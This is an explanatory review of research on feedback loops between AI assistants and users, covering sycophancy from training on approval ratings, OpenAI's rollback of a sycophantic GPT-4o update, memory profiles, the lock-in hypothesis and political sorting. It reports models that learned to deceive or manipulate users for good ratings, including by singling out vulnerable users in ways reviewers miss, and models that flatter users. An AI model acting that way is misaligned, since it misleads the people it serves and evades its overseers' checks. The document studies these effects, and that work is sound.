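In the first case, the learner's average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero. The observer can guess that the learner's latest choice is the best option, and over time these guesses do almost as well as the learner's own choices. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the learner likes the other options. Two viewers may both settle on thrillers, although one likes comedies almost as much and the other hates them. Once they have settled, neither watches comedies, so their choices don't show the difference.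 An assistant would need to know this difference to decide whether to suggest a comedy when there are no thrillers left.

The second kind of learner keeps picking inferior options occasionally, and more often when the difference in value is smaller. The user who chose between jazz and folk in the section on long-run engagement followed the same rule. An observer who knows how consistently this learner follows their preferences can work out the relative values of all the options, because the learner's inconsistency provides variation that the first learner's choices lack.

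Abdel Sadek and colleagues' observer only watches, whereas an assistant also influences what the user tries. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026) analyses a provider that controls what consumers experience while they learn their own tastes. Suppose a listener overrates jazz by 0.2 and underrates blues by 0.2. A playlist split equally between them is exactly as enjoyable as the listener expected, so the listener never discovers either mistake. Playing one genre at a time would reveal both. To design such a playlist deliberately, a provider would need to know both the listener's true tastes and their mistaken ones. But any service that always plays the same mix makes it hard for listeners to learn which part they enjoy.

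### Training on approval

Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers. If people approve of answers that agree with them, training can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users or agrees with them when it should correct them.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. This makes the problem easy to miss, since a reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

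In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

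Such a trial can't reveal a flaw in the ratings themselves. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 30 percent of answers that agree with them and 20 percent of answers that correct them. A model that agrees more often will then score higher both in training and in a trial judged by the same ratings. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The episode shows that a real product can learn to please its users too much, but OpenAI did not report whether the update changed what users wanted or believed.

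But people don't always reward agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people compared answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

When users made invalid moral claims, the preference for the more agreeable answer depended on who was judging. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset that samples people from five countries to study their differing values, it was −2.3 points. Developers may therefore be able to reduce sycophancy by changing whom they ask and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train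 models on the different collections to test this.

They did show that training can produce sycophancy without any human approval. They selected 20 values that seemed likely to cause it, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write grading instructions for each. One set rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained for 1,000 steps under such instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of cases, compared with 36.9 percent when the instructions favoured the opposite values. After ten steps, the gap had been 0.3 percentage points. When they picked values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

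Developers may also have a commercial reason to keep a sycophantic model. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who talked to a sycophantic model rated their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. A company that judges its models by how many users return would count that as a success.

### Memory and user profiles

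An assistant that remembers its users could become more sycophantic without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same questions with and without a one-paragraph profile of the fictional user asking them. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by 0.3 to 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 7.0. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the increase depended on the match between profile and question and not just on the added text.

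*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports more agreement with memory profiles in several models, but not in Llama 4 Scout. OpenAI reported that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

These findings suggest a possible loop in which the assistant records a user's opinion and agrees with it, the user repeats it with more confidence, and the assistant treats this as confirmation. But both studies measured only how the models respond, not whether the users change.

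### Do assistants change their users?

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or with a stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other regardless of their answer. After talking for five minutes, 70.1 percent of those who talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who talked to a stranger. The strangers may account for part of the gap, because people who had wanted a human partner received less emotional support than they had expected.

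Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. People could choose both. Every participant used ChatGPT, so these changes could partly reflect outside events. Comparing the randomly assigned conversation topics gives stronger evidence. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people told to discuss personal matters and fell by 1.2 points among those given impersonal topics. These are stated preferences, and the trial did not track whom people later turned to for support.

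Sycophantic assistants may also affect how people feel about interacting with one another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed users over time in an experiment and found the effect its title describes, but it found no difference in emotional well-being between users of sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants.

Tailoring arguments to the person seems to have a small effect on political attitudes compared with the choice of model, its training and its rhetorical strategy. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which measured attitudes on a 100-point scale before and after people talked to a language model or read a message from one. *Tailored to you* also cites a study in which messages matched to people's psychological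 profiles were more persuasive than generic ones.

Akbulut and colleagues tested memory more directly in their own experiment, in which 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot over five days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's had a summary of a survey they had filled in, and a third's had a summary, regenerated daily, of all their previous conversations. People felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more useful, but personalisation made no detectable difference to either trend. Repeated use therefore explains most of the change.

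The group with memory showed one sign of feedback. The number of personal details people shared per conversation rose by about 0.25 a day, compared with 0.16 in the group without personalisation. This result was exploratory, and the difference in the overall averages was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the result holds up, the memory leads users to reveal more, and what they reveal is then added to the memory. Akbulut and colleagues did not report whether the summaries were accurate or changed what people wanted from their relationships.

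### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models and their users can make each other certain of something false. Models learn opinions from people and repeat them to other people, whose opinions then enter the next round of training. Users who treat the model's answer as independent evidence therefore count their own opinions twice.

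In one mathematical model, everyone tries to estimate an unknown number. Each user makes noisy measurements and also consults an AI, which learns only from the users. Suppose there are 100 users, the AI gives each user's evidence 20 percent of its stated weight, and each user discounts the AI's evidence by the same factor. If the users' evidence starts with a combined weight of 1, the AI receives 0.2. Each user then adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a total of 4 across all users. The original evidence has returned to the users with four times its initial weight, without any new measurements.

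After five such trips, the first measurements count 1,024 times. New measurements arrive at a constant rate, so the early ones increasingly outweigh them, and the group becomes certain of an estimate that depends mostly on the errors in the earliest measurements. Qiu and colleagues proved that this happens if the product of the number of users and the two levels of trust is greater than 1. Otherwise, the group converges to the truth.

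If the AI adds up its users' evidence, levels of trust just above 10 percent are enough for lock-in with 100 users, and lock-in looks almost inevitable for a chatbot with millions. If the AI instead averaged the 100 users' opinions, giving each a weight of 1/100, the product would equal the users' trust in the AI. Lock-in would then occur only if users gave the AI's evidence more than its stated weight. Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows, and that fact-checking and other outside information also work against lock-in.

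They also simulated the loop with language models in both roles. A hundred simulated people held opinions on a controversial topic and repeatedly consulted an authority, which summarised the group's opinions and presented the summary as expertise. On all four topics, the group converged on a view near one end of the scale. The simulation had no source of new facts and involved no real people, so it shows that the loop can occur but doesn't measure how strong it is outside the simulation.

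Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of ChatGPT conversations from about 167,000 people. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, mainly concepts about morality, politics or religion. Over the year, this diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but the result was statistically significant on only two.

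This is weak evidence that beliefs converged. People may ask a new version about different things without changing their minds, and something else may have changed around the same dates. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why diversity dropped and call for randomised experiments.

If double counting is the cause, models could learn to discount repeated information. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests this in a simulated loop in which people pass on a model's own reports without adding evidence. Training models to give these reports less weight reduced the resulting drift by 65 to 91 percent on average, depending on the model and the comparison.

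A loop can also make models diverge. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on synthetic feedback, one mostly from Democrats and the other mostly from Republicans. Depending on the model, the copies gave different answers to 12 to 41 percent of new questions on which the parties disagree. In a smaller test, training both copies on feedback from the whole population reduced the disagreement from 32 to 4 percent. Pooling feedback keeps models similar, but it also creates the situation that worries Qiu and colleagues, in which one model learns from everyone and advises everyone.

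### From influence to a full loop

A full loop requires that the system changes its users and then learns from the changed users. The studies differ in how much of this they observed:

| Evidence | Change in users | System learns from their responses |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Stated preference for AI support rose | Not studied |
| OpenAI's update | Not reported | Yes, from ratings |
| Akbulut and colleagues, memory group | Closer to the chatbot, perhaps more open | Yes, through daily summaries |
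| Qiu and colleagues, simulation | Simulated opinions converged | Yes |
| Qiu and colleagues, ChatGPT logs | Less varied messages, cause unknown | Assumed |
| Törnberg and colleagues, simulation | Simulated users sorted themselves by party | Yes |

Only the simulations show the full loop. Among real people, the memory group comes closest, but five days is short, and repeated use produced most of the changes even without memory.

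A longer experiment could give one group an assistant that keeps updating its estimate of their preferences, a second group an assistant that keeps its first-day estimate, and a third group no assistant. After some months, researchers would ask everyone what they want, without going through the assistant. Differences between the third group and the other two would show the assistant's influence, and a difference between the first two would show what the updating adds. Comparing people's answers with the assistant's estimates would show how accurate those estimates are. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to run randomised trials of this kind, but that outside researchers could also run them using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.
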